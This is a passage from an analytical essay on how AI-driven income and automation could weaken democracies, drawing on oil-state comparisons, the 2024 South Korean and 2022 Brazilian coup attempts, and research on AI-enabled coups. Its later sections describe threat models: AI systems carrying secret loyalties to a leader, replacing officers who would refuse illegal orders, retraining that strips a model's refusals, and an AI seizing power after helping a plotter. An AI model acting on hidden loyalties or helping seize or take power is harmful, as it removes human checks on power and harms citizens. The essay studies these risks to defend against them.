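| Timor-Leste | 40% of GDP; fund pays 85% of state spending | None | 2007, 2017, 2018 and 2023 | The two main parties gave up a shared hold on the money | No dominant party; peacekeepers until 2012 |
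| Guyana | Over 37% of government revenue and rising | Fragile since 1992 | Five-month refusal to leave in 2020 | Little; both main parties have a weak record | A regional court and foreign pressure ended the refusal |
| Botswana | About a third of government revenue in normal years | New, with no change of ruling party until 2024 | First defeat of the ruling party, 2024 | Concession within two days; presidents kept to term limits | Crushing defeat during a diamond slump |
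| Venezuela | Most government revenue in the 1960s and 1970s | Three years in the 1940s, then from 1958 | Narrow defeat in 1968; coups in 1992; gradual takeover after 1999 | The 1969 handover after a very close result | Loyal troops stopped the 1992 coups; weak oversight made the later takeover easier |

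## How income from AI would differ from income from oil

Oil income reduces a state's need for taxes but doesn't replace its workers. The government of Timor-Leste could pay most of its bills from a petroleum fund, but it still needed Timorese people to teach, keep the peace and run the ministries. AI might do those jobs too, so a state that lived on income from AI could need its citizens less than any oil state has. It might also have less money than an oil state, because private companies own most AI and the government would have to tax them to get a share.

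### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the idea of the resource curse to AI. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Powerful actors, mainly states and large companies, invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the actors' hold on power by voting or revolting.
2. AI will come to do almost all work better and more cheaply than people can.
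3. States and companies will then earn their money from AI, and spending on people will bring in little or nothing.
4. Those that go on spending on people will fall behind competitors that don't.
5. So powerful actors will stop investing in people, and most people will be unable to support themselves.

Parents may still prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine reply that this gives the state no reason to pay for schools. They also suggest corporate taxes' share of revenue as a warning sign. In 2022 that share was 11.5% in the average OECD country (the OECD's members are mostly rich democracies), and they think the curse will be taking hold when such countries' revenue starts to look like that of oil states such as Norway, where the share is about 30%. By that measure Norway has had the curse for years, but they treat it as an exception that escaped through excellent governance, and they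 doubt that many countries could copy it.

The argument omits a step, because votes would have to lose their power over the government before a democracy stopped investing in people. AI removes the taxes and profits that people bring in, but not their votes. A government that voters can remove for closing schools has a reason to keep them open, even if no pupil will ever pay tax. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts hopeless, but they use this to argue that autocracies will succumb to the curse, and they think democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

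Some of Drago and Laine's own evidence suggests that a threat to rulers can be enough to make them provide for their people, without any economic return. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog that attributes the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt, but they object that rulers who give in to a threat can return to repression once it has passed. This worry is reasonable for an autocracy like Oman, but in a democracy the next election renews the threat.

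They accept that an incentive to change doesn't guarantee change, but argue that incentives shape societies in the long run. Bronze weapons, for instance, were effective but scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. But bronze and iron changed who could fight, not who earned the income, so the example is better evidence for worries about automated armies than for worries about windfalls.

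### Decline that nobody intends

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to abandon the public. They argue that people influence a state by voting and protesting, and also by doing the work and paying the taxes it depends on, which gives it a reason to look after them whether or not they ask. They think the second influence may matter more and is hard to notice because we have never seen a society without it.

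In their account, states automate because it is cheaper and rival states are doing it. Each step may look like an improvement, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and eventually what the existing law is. Elections continue, but they affect less of what the government does, and it faces fewer consequences for ignoring voters.

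This could happen without any parliament voting to cut benefits. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, simulate automation in the 27 countries of the European Union. In their model, benefits that rise only with prices or wages shrink as a share of the economy, because automation makes total income grow faster than either. People who live on benefits then fall further behind.

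Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but have less and less say. The Norway commenter predicted that even the poorest Norwegians would be rich. That could come true even if elections had stopped mattering, so shared wealth would not prove that democracy had survived.

Nobody in this process takes or keeps office illegally, so a norm against coups would not prevent it. A prime minister who would never ignore an election result could automate the tax office with a clear conscience. Preventing the process would require a different norm, such as a belief that the state should continue to need its citizens, and politicians have had little reason to develop one.

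The argument relies heavily on the comparison with oil states, and resource wealth has had little measurable effect on established democracies on average. But those democracies all still needed their citizens' work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change.

### How much a strike would stop

Oil production needs few workers, but it doesn't replace workers elsewhere. The share of Norwegians in the labour force rose during the oil decades. AI could reduce the need for work in every industry, including oil.

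Workers in the United States received 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, already the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). By another measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income earned in the country between July and September. If that continues, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share.

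AI probably caused little of this decline, though it could continue it. The decline began long before companies had today's models. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that the economy's productivity gains so far predate AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers, though he saw signs that it was replacing some younger and less experienced ones.

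Workers' share of income is also an imperfect measure of their leverage, which depends on what would stop if they withdrew their work. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny fraction of national income but can ground every flight. Bastani and colleagues' model is an extreme case, in which every task is essential and only people can do some of them. Workers in such an economy might earn 5% of its income, but a general strike would still halt all production. On the other hand, workers who earn half of national income have little leverage if their employers could replace them with software within a week.

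Citizens could therefore keep their leverage well into a long decline in their share of income, then lose it quickly once AI could do the last essential tasks. Before that point, the few people still doing those tasks would have great bargaining power. Like the ten citizens in Fearon's model who could bring down a government, they could use it to protect everyone or to get a better deal for themselves.

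AI may not take over all the essential tasks. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and AI passes it. The economist Daniel Susskind expects us to insist on human beings in some roles, such as medicine and politics, even where machines could do the work. If officials and politicians stayed human for that reason, they would keep some leverage that most workers had lost.

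### Who gets the income first

Most of Norway's oil rent reaches the treasury, through heavy taxes and state ownership. Income from AI goes first to private owners, including AI developers, chip makers, energy companies and the businesses that use AI to cut costs. The state receives only what it can tax, and most tax systems rely on income from work, which AI would reduce. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment provided about 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of Britain's. In the United States, taxes add about 25% to the cost of labour and only 5% to the cost of software and equipment.

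To illustrate the effect on revenue with invented rates, suppose a country's income is 100 and the government taxes wages at 40% and income from capital at 20%.

| Workers' share of income | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Capital tax rate needed to raise 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 30 | 24% |
| 30% | 12 | 14 | 26 | 29% |
| 5% | 2 | 19 | 21 | 32% |

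In the bottom row, the government has lost a third of its revenue. But if AI also made the economy grow by about half, revenue would return to 32 with no change in tax rates, and more growth would raise it above that. Owners of capital would then pay about 90% of the government's revenue, up from a quarter at the start.

In the model of Bastani and colleagues, the early stages of AI look more like a strain on public finances than a windfall. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. If public services grow as fast as demand for them, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of national income, almost entirely because income moves from wages to more lightly taxed capital. If governments hold services at their current level, the deficit falls by 1.5% instead. Whether AI improves or worsens public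 finances therefore depends largely on the level of public services that voters demand and get.

A government that gets its revenue from AI companies would also be less free than one that owns an oil field, because large taxpayers can threaten to leave or to fund the opposition. In Wiens's terms, a ruler would value the companies' loyalty, and their threat to withdraw it would be credible. They might use that position to stop a would-be dictator, but as with the ten citizens, they might accept protection for themselves instead. Companies could also gain influence over government without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and Dorrell warns of governments that respond to a narrower set of corporate interests.

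### Size, staying power and borders

Oil runs out and its price falls, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine point out that AI won't run out and will probably keep improving, so states that depend on it for income would have less reason to prepare for a future without it.

But a large income from AI isn't necessarily a large rent. Oil earns a rent because the supply of oil that is cheap to extract is limited. An AI company can earn one only while competitors can't offer something as good for less. Barr wrote that AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", with widely shared gains, if AI companies keep competing, but that the gains would go mainly to the owners if a handful of companies win. If competition continues, few companies would have large AI rents for a government to tax or a dictator to capture. Workers could still lose their leverage,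 because cheap AI would replace them at least as well as expensive AI.

Oil fields also can't move, which is partly why Norway can tax them so heavily. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that AI companies can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Data centres are harder to move, but a company can build the next one elsewhere. Taxing capital can also be expensive. Dorrell cites a study by International Monetary Fund researchers in which a 15% tax on capital income in Britain reduced household income by more than twice the amount it raised.

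For most countries, income from AI would go first to companies abroad. The leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and Irwin and colleagues expect the countries that host these companies and the most advanced chips to gain far more than the rest. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners own the new capital, public finances get worse even when governments keep services at their current level, because income paid abroad escapes consumption taxes and often capital taxes.

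This is a serious problem for the Norway argument, which assumes that powerful AI would put other rich democracies in the position of a Norway living on rents. At best, that would be true only of the few countries able to tax the main AI companies. A country that imports its AI could lose its workers' leverage and much of its tax base without receiving any windfall to share.

### Proposals to share the income

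Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. A 10% tax on a service that costs a dollar would raise ten cents for the country where the customer uses it, wherever the company keeps its servers or its profits. They would exempt sales to other businesses to avoid discouraging investment. Companies could underreport their tokens, so the providers of computing power would check the count. Customers who run a model on their own machines would be harder to tax.

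Other consumption taxes have the same advantage, because shoppers are harder to move abroad than profits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that they would probably work during the transition but might fail under full automation. Irwin and colleagues describe a stage when AI systems consume resources as well as produce them. A tax on people's shopping would then miss much of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI capital itself.

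Governments could also own part of the industry. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews proposals including sovereign wealth funds, a tax that companies would pay in shares, and the windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Public ownership would solve much of the tax problem, but it would also make AI more like oil, because the income would go straight to whoever controlled the government.

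Drago and Laine would rather spread control of AI itself, first by building tools that make people more productive and later by giving individuals AI systems that they control. If every citizen instead owned shares in AI companies, the state would again depend on taxes that citizens pay, but citizens could withhold little. Workers who strike stop producing, but an AI company would keep producing even if its small shareholders opposed the government, and the state could collect its tax before the company paid them a dividend.

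### People who already produce nothing

Democracies already spend a lot on people who will never repay it. A hip operation for an 85-year-old brings in no future taxes, and neither does lifelong care for somebody too disabled to work. The need for taxable workers can't explain this spending, so the first premise of the intelligence curse is true only if votes, or the beliefs of the people who govern, explain much of it.

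Voters would also keep their formal power over taxes if none of them had jobs. An AI company has no army and relies on police and courts to uphold its title to its data centres, so it depends on the state as much as a pensioner does. If voters control the state, they can tax the company as heavily as they like, though it might move. Voters have already begun to use this power. According to Reuters, a backlash against the rapid AI buildout helped swing the US midterm elections of November 2026.

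Competition between states would not necessarily force them to abandon their people either. Suppose a government now spends 40% of national income, and AI makes the economy ten times larger. The same spending would take 4% of the new income. A rival that spent nothing on its people would free up at most that 4% for other uses, though even 4% might tempt a government in a close arms race. The actual share would probably be higher, because people want better services as they get richer.

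One reply is that pensioners have children and grandchildren who work. A government that stopped pensions would anger the people who staff its hospitals and pay its taxes, and who also expect to grow old. If nobody worked, this indirect protection would disappear along with the direct protection that workers have. The reply has some merit, but democracies also pay state pensions to people who never had children. Perhaps they have never needed to make the distinction, because pensioners as a group have plenty of working relatives.

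More importantly, votes count only because people enforce the results. Officials tally them, and soldiers and police obey the winner. A retired Norwegian's vote is worth as much as an engineer's because thousands of people who do have leverage treat the two votes as equal. We have no example of a country where everyone depended on the state and the state depended on hardly anyone. The welfare state is therefore good evidence that individuals can keep an equal vote without being economically useful, but much weaker evidence that a whole population could.

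People who expect to lose their leverage can use it beforehand. Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in scriptwriting after a 2023 strike, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Irwin and colleagues similarly want governments to pass AI taxes while those governments still have a reason to care about citizens' needs. A law passed early would still need enforcing later, but it is harder for a government to repeal a payment that everybody receives than to avoid introducing one.

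### If only the money changed

Suppose AI makes a democracy very rich and replaces most of its private-sector workers, while its soldiers and officials are still human. In the notation from the Norwegian case, *B*, the gain from seizing power, rises with the income the government controls. The chance of success, *p*, rises somewhat too, since a general strike or a refusal to pay taxes no longer does much damage. But anyone who wants to ignore an election still needs soldiers and officials to cooperate.

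According to the norm account, democracy survives if elites have scruples that no prize can outweigh. Ordinary scruples might not be enough, given how large the prize could become. Conditional norms should hold as long as each party expects its rivals to keep them, and money changes that expectation only if one party begins to fear what the other would do with it.

AI poses a new problem for the satiation argument. Defeated politicians such as Jimmy Carter could earn a good living from writing books and sitting on company boards, but AI might do those jobs too. In a fully automated economy, a politician without a fortune who lost office would live on whatever the state gave everyone else. That life might be very comfortable, but it would depend on the goodwill of the winners.

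The constraint account predicts that an open seizure of power would still usually fail, because enough soldiers and officials could refuse to take part. In Fearon's model, citizens would have more to protect. Gradual subversion would be a greater danger, which would depend on how much of the money incumbents could spend as they liked. In the example from Caselli and Tesei's model, an incumbent competes fairly only while the government's windfall is below 5.1. If AI companies earn 20 and the state taxes them at 20%, it gets 4 and elections stay fair. At 40% it gets 8, and the incumbent starts to buy an advantage. The higher tax makes generous sharing possible, but it also gives the incumbent more reason to stay in office. Paying the money directly to citizens under a fixed formula would keep it out of the incumbent's hands as long as officials followed the formula.

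The two accounts also differ on who would get the money. If politicians support schools and pensions because they think people are owed them, the funding should continue even though the spending brings in no taxes. If they respond only to pressure, the money should go to whoever can still hurt the government. Voters can do that at elections, so pensions would probably survive. Soldiers and officials can do it at any time, so their pay should rise faster than everyone else's. Timor-Leste's generous payments to veterans suggest that this can happen in a country with free elections.

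## Whose cooperation a seizure of power needs, and how AI changes it

A president who wants to ignore an election result needs thousands of people to go along with it, few of whom helped plan it. Soldiers must surround the parliament, technicians keep approved broadcasts on air, and officials keep paying salaries. Most of them must decide within hours whether to cooperate, without knowing what the others will do.

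### Backing the likely winner

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied such decisions in *Seizing Power* (2014), using data on coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh counted at least one attempt in 80% of sub-Saharan African countries and 67% of Latin American ones. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer does best by doing what the other officers do, rather than a battle, which the stronger force wins, or a violent election, which the more popular side wins.

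Officers who back the losing side may be imprisoned or executed, and in a fight they would face their own colleagues. Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They chose the side they expected to win, partly for their own sake and partly because they felt responsible for their soldiers.

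Coup plotters seize a broadcasting station and announce that they have already won in order to convince the commanders of military units. Singh explains in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that if these commanders believe a junta is in charge, they will support it, and it will then be in charge. A broadcast can also defeat a coup. In 1981 the king of Spain went on television in military uniform to oppose one, and it collapsed.

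Some arithmetic shows how scruples fit into this. Suppose an officer loses *L* by ending up on the losing side, *q* is the coup's chance of success, and *m* is the officer's aversion to taking part. On average, joining costs (1 − *q*)*L* + *m* and staying loyal costs *qL*, so the officer joins only if

*q* > ½ + *m*/(2*L*)

If *L* is 100, an officer without scruples joins if the coup's chance of success is above 50%. An officer whose scruples weigh 40 joins only if that chance is above 70%, and one whose scruples weigh over 100 never joins.

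In a hypothetical group of ten commanders, each judges a coup's chances by the share of the ten they expect to join. Four would never join because they think the coup is wrong, three would join only if they expected more than 70% to take part, and three only if they expected more than 50%. Since at most six could join, the three who need more than 70% refuse. That leaves only three possible supporters, so they refuse too. If a researcher interviewed the other six, they could truthfully say that they refused because the coup was going to fail, even though it was going to fail because four commanders objected to it on moral grounds.

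Ideology and loyalty seem to matter a good deal, even if most officers only follow the crowd. Orbach raises two cases against Singh. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not follow the plotters while he was alive. In Japan in February 1936, rebels seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. The soldiers regarded him as divine, so his order settled the matter. Orbach also objects that most of Singh's case studies come from one country. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the broadcasts but failed because loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

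Somebody also has to organise the seizure of power. *Social Origins of Dictatorships* (Naidu, Robinson and Young, 2021) studies who organised the coup in Haiti in September 1991, when soldiers overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide. Aristide had collected more tax from the few families that dominated the import trade, and had introduced price controls. In the paper's model, one family's effort towards a coup makes other families' efforts more worthwhile, so the families with the best-connected relatives and partners put in the most effort.

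The US Treasury later published a sanctions list of people it accused of supporting the coup. Naidu and colleagues matched the list to genealogies and business records, and found that better-connected families were more likely to appear on it, even after allowing for their economic interests. When Haiti was undemocratic again between 2004 and 2006, the prices of goods these families imported rose relative to other prices. Naidu and colleagues caution that the connections may not have caused families to take part, and American intelligence may simply have noticed prominent families more easily. Many people may want to end a democracy but be unable to organise its overthrow. Even these families needed other people to do the fighting, and some wealthy Haitians reportedly offered soldiers and police up to $5,000 each.

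### South Korea, December 2024

An incumbent who tries to seize more power has an advantage over most plotters because soldiers and officials already obey the incumbent's orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea had that advantage when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and his defence minister and several of the country's most senior commanders took part. South Korea's wealth did not stop him from trying. Its income per head was over 30,000 dollars, far above the level at which democracies had almost stopped collapsing in Przeworski and Limongi's data.

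The constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by majority vote, so Yoon had to keep its members from voting. According to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026), lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police and voted to repeal the decree. The cabinet then lifted it, a few hours after it was declared.

Several officers later described orders they had not carried out. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out of the chamber. Kwak said he considered this plainly illegal and thought the soldiers who did it could be prosecuted, though a brigade commander testified that Kwak had passed the order on to him. Kim Hyung-ki, a battalion commander, testified that he received such an order and did not act on it. He told the court he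 was loyal to the organisation and not to a person, and invited it to punish him for disobedience. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the command that defends Seoul, testified that he told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly.

Many other soldiers obeyed only in part. Troops on their way to seize election computers stopped and waited elsewhere after military lawyers objected to the operation. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he appealed.

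Kwak cited both conviction and fear of punishment, and Korean officers had reason for both in their country's history. Special forces killed civilians in Gwangju in 1980, and in 1996 courts convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, over those killings and the coup that preceded them. Both men were later pardoned, but officers in 2024 knew that even a successful coup could end in a trial years later.

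Singh's account only partly explains the night. Officers disobeyed before the Assembly voted, when it was still unclear who would win, so they were not just joining the winner. But opposition politicians were broadcasting themselves entering the building, and every soldier with a phone could see that the country had not accepted martial law.

An earlier operation suggests how much this publicity mattered. In December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison for having the military fly drones into North Korea to provoke an attack, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court found that he had wanted a pretext for martial law. Most of those involved could have taken the flights for an ordinary secret operation against an enemy, whereas nobody could mistake the purpose of dragging lawmakers out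 of their chamber. Officers who would refuse to join a coup may still help to prepare one if they don't recognise it.

### Brazil, 2022 to 2023

Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022. That December, he and his defence minister talked to the heads of the armed forces about a draft decree for overturning the result. Bolsonaro has maintained that he considered only options the constitution allowed.

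The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, testified that he asked the defence minister whether the draft would keep the winner from taking office. He then refused to accept a copy and left the meeting. Baptista also testified that the army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, had told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes denied threatening an arrest but said he had warned Bolsonaro that the army would not support him and that he could be in legal trouble. Baptista said the navy commander, Almir Garnier, had offered his forces, but Garnier denied it.

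On 8 January 2023, a week after the new president took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the supreme court and the presidential palace. Many of them called for the army to step in, but it did not. In September 2025 a supreme court panel convicted Bolsonaro and seven allies of attempting a coup, with one judge dissenting in Bolsonaro's case. It sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison and Garnier to 24 years.

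Baptista told investigators that the coup would probably have gone ahead if Freire Gomes had agreed. We would expect this from Singh's theory, since other officers would have seen the head of the army as the person most likely to decide who won.

Fear of prison is a weaker explanation for these refusals than for those in South Korea. Brazil had given its last military rulers an amnesty in 1979, and its courts had never before convicted generals of an attempted coup. Bolsonaro's allies also attacked Freire Gomes and Baptista as traitors for refusing. Baptista, in particular, seems to have acted out of conviction. But foreign governments had quickly recognised the winner, and American officials had urged the Brazilian military to respect the election, so the commanders could also see that a coup might leave Brazil isolated. They did not report the plan to prosecutors. In November, while crowds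 outside army bases were calling for a coup, all three service commanders had signed a statement defending people's right to protest. Freire Gomes and Baptista seem to have been unwilling to help overturn the election, but they did not do much else to protect it.

Officers may also claim better motives after a coup than they had when they planned it. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls people who explained very convincingly that they had staged a coup because an elected leader had become less democratic. He would then discover that they had begun plotting years earlier, in very different circumstances.

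If the courts are right, neither president's own scruples stopped him, and the refusals of subordinates did. This evidence supports the constraint account in both cases. It also suggests that norms among officers were part of the constraint, though we can't tell how large a part.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this check. People who seize power have always needed many others to help them or at least stand aside. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could manage with very few people. They worry about three ways this could happen:

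- A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally and not to the law.
- Someone could secretly build such a loyalty into systems that an army or a government then adopts in good faith.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

In the example of the ten commanders, AI would not have to replace all ten. Suppose that systems loyal to the president replace the four who would never join and two who need more than a 70% chance. Six of the ten commands are now certain to back the coup. The three officers without scruples then join, which makes nine, and then the last officer joins too. These four would all have refused before, and their scruples haven't changed.

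Armies replace their equipment more slowly than software improves, and a robot army would need factories, spare parts and years of visible purchases. Voters and legislators would have time to react, and human officers would stay in charge of most units for a long while. But a seizure of power may need only a small part of an army. Prosecutors counted roughly 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police in Yoon's attempt. A few thousand machines that reliably carry out their orders could decide the outcome if most of the army waits to see who is winning, but they would not be nearly enough if the rest of the army fights back.

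A president using a loyal AI system to seize power might face courts, states, companies and foreign governments with systems of their own, which could expose the plan or defend against it. How much this helps depends on what these rivals control and what they want. A company with an excellent model has no troops, and a foreign government may prefer to make a deal with the winner. The best systems might also belong to a few people who know one another well. In Naidu and colleagues' model, a group with a few very well-connected members at its centre can organise a coup more easily.

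Machines are also limited in what they can do after the initial seizure. Someone who has taken the parliament still has to run hospitals, repair power lines and collect taxes in a country full of hostile people. As long as that work needs humans, workers can refuse to do it. But they face the same coordination problem as protesters, and widespread obstruction takes time to organise.

A ruler who relies on AI must also trust it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to take power itself, since few humans would be left to control it. That risk should deter a cautious plotter, but an overconfident one might not see it. Everyone else would lose their democracy whether the plotter or the AI ended up in power.

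### AI systems that refuse

If AI takes over the work of officers and officials, it could also take over their role in refusing illegal orders. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic".

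The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, covered the subject more briefly and ruled out using the models for "eroding participation in civic processes". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. In a coup those boundaries would matter most, because faithfulness to intent alone could mean obeying the person giving the orders.

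For a leader planning a coup, an AI model's trained refusal to help is a constraint, just as an officer's refusal is. It is less clear whether the model's refusal is also a norm. A model that refuses regardless of what other systems do, and without any threat of punishment, behaves as if it held a moral norm in Bicchieri's sense. Its refusal would not depend on a prediction of who will win, so it could keep refusing in a situation where Singh's officers would change sides.

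But an officer's scruples come from decades of upbringing and experience, and no president can change them quickly. A developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, and so can an employee with enough access, a thief who has copied the model, or a government that can compel the developer to cooperate. If the developer has published the model for download, anyone can retrain it. How well a model's trained refusal to help seize power protects democracy therefore depends on how well the model is secured against retraining.

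Copies of a model also tend to make the same decision. Human commanders differ in their scruples, so a president who replaces one of ten still has to worry about the other nine. If the same model runs all ten units, changing that model changes all of them. Its refusal to help seize power could be more reliable than a human army's while it lasts, and then disappear everywhere at once. Using models from several developers would reduce that risk, provided the developers don't all answer to the same person.

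Even an AI system that would sincerely refuse to help with a coup has to recognise that an order is part of one. South Korean presidents may lawfully declare martial law in a real emergency, and Yoon's officers could turn on a television to judge whether there was one. An AI system might know only what its operator tells it. A plotter could also divide the work into tasks that look harmless, such as planning a convoy, updating a list of addresses, or flying drones across a border. A model cautious enough to refuse all such tasks would be useless to an army defending a democracy.

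Davidson and colleagues therefore don't rely on refusals alone. They want developers to check models for hidden loyalties, and governments to share access to the strongest systems among several bodies that can watch one another. These are constraints on the people who control AI, and people would have to enforce them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has tested who gets to set such limits. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the dispute went as follows:

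1. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. It refused on 26 February.
3. On 3 March he determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
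4. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one.

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A federal court in California had ruled for the company over a parallel designation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

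Nobody in the case was planning a coup, and the limits in dispute were contract terms, which are easier to remove than behaviour a model has learned. The government also has a serious argument that elected leaders and the law decide how the army may act in a democracy, and that a company able to switch off or alter the army's software has a veto that voters did not give it. Officers who followed a supplier's instructions over a lawful order would themselves threaten democracy. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

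That ability would also let a developer maintain a refusal against a government's wishes. If governments can punish companies for refusing, companies will be less willing to refuse, and the customer can turn to a supplier with fewer conditions. Singh makes a similar point about international norms against coups in Inkstick's *When Putsch Comes to Shove*, where he calls the penalties "weak and inconsistently applied", partly because Western governments put security relationships first. A developer's commitment may be sincere, but the dispute suggests that keeping it can harm the company even in a country with independent courts. It might be better to put the limits in legislation and have courts enforce them, so that neither the company nor the department could change them alone.

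### Helping citizens act together

AI could also help citizens check a ruler. In Weingast's and Fearon's models, a ruler gets away with abuses when citizens disagree about what counts as an abuse or don't know how many others would resist. AI systems could read every contract a ministry signs, compare thousands of polling-station tallies overnight, and explain to each voter in plain language what a change to the election law would do. They may be good at connecting the small steps of a gradual subversion, which relies on nobody doing so.

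People need to detect cheating by the government and also know that others have detected it. Singh says in the interview with On the Media that Twitter spreads information well but "spreads it privately". People watching a broadcast know that everyone else has heard it too. During the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, soldiers seized the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan appeared on another channel through an aide's phone, and crowds then surrounded the tanks. Millions of separate conversations with an AI assistant could convince every citizen that the government had cheated, yet leave each unsure whether anyone else was convinced. Published findings checked by several independent bodies would do more to show people that others knew too, much as election monitors do in Fearon's account.

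Governments would have the same tools. An incumbent could use AI to identify organisers before a protest begins, or to flood the news with forged tally sheets until people stopped believing the real ones. Orbach describes how Boris Yeltsin's supporters helped defeat the Soviet coup of 1991 by spreading misinformation about the plotters' weakness, so even the defenders of an elected government may be tempted to deceive people. Once citizens have noticed the abuse and organised, they still need something to withhold or somebody to obstruct. If machines guard the parliament and do people's jobs, a large crowd may give a ruler no reason to leave, unless the machines refuse to act against the crowd.

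### What each account predicts

A leader who controls obedient AI that can do all this work could, like the wearer of Plato's ring of invisibility, seize power with little fear of being stopped or punished. Whether the leader tries then depends only on how much they would gain and how averse they are to doing it. On the norm account, most leaders of settled democracies would still leave office after losing an election, whereas on the constraint account one would eventually refuse.

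The two accounts lead to different predictions even for the years before AI can do everything. If constraints protect democracy, we would expect more attempts to seize power as armies and ministries automate, and ambitious leaders would first automate the units and offices most likely to refuse their orders. They would also resist rules that let their AI systems disobey. If elites' own norms protect democracy, leaders would decide what to automate based on cost and usefulness, and they would readily accept such rules because they would lose no power they meant to use. Leaders with conditional norms, however, might stop accepting limits once they suspected that a rival was preparing to abandon them.

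## Whether norms last when nothing enforces them

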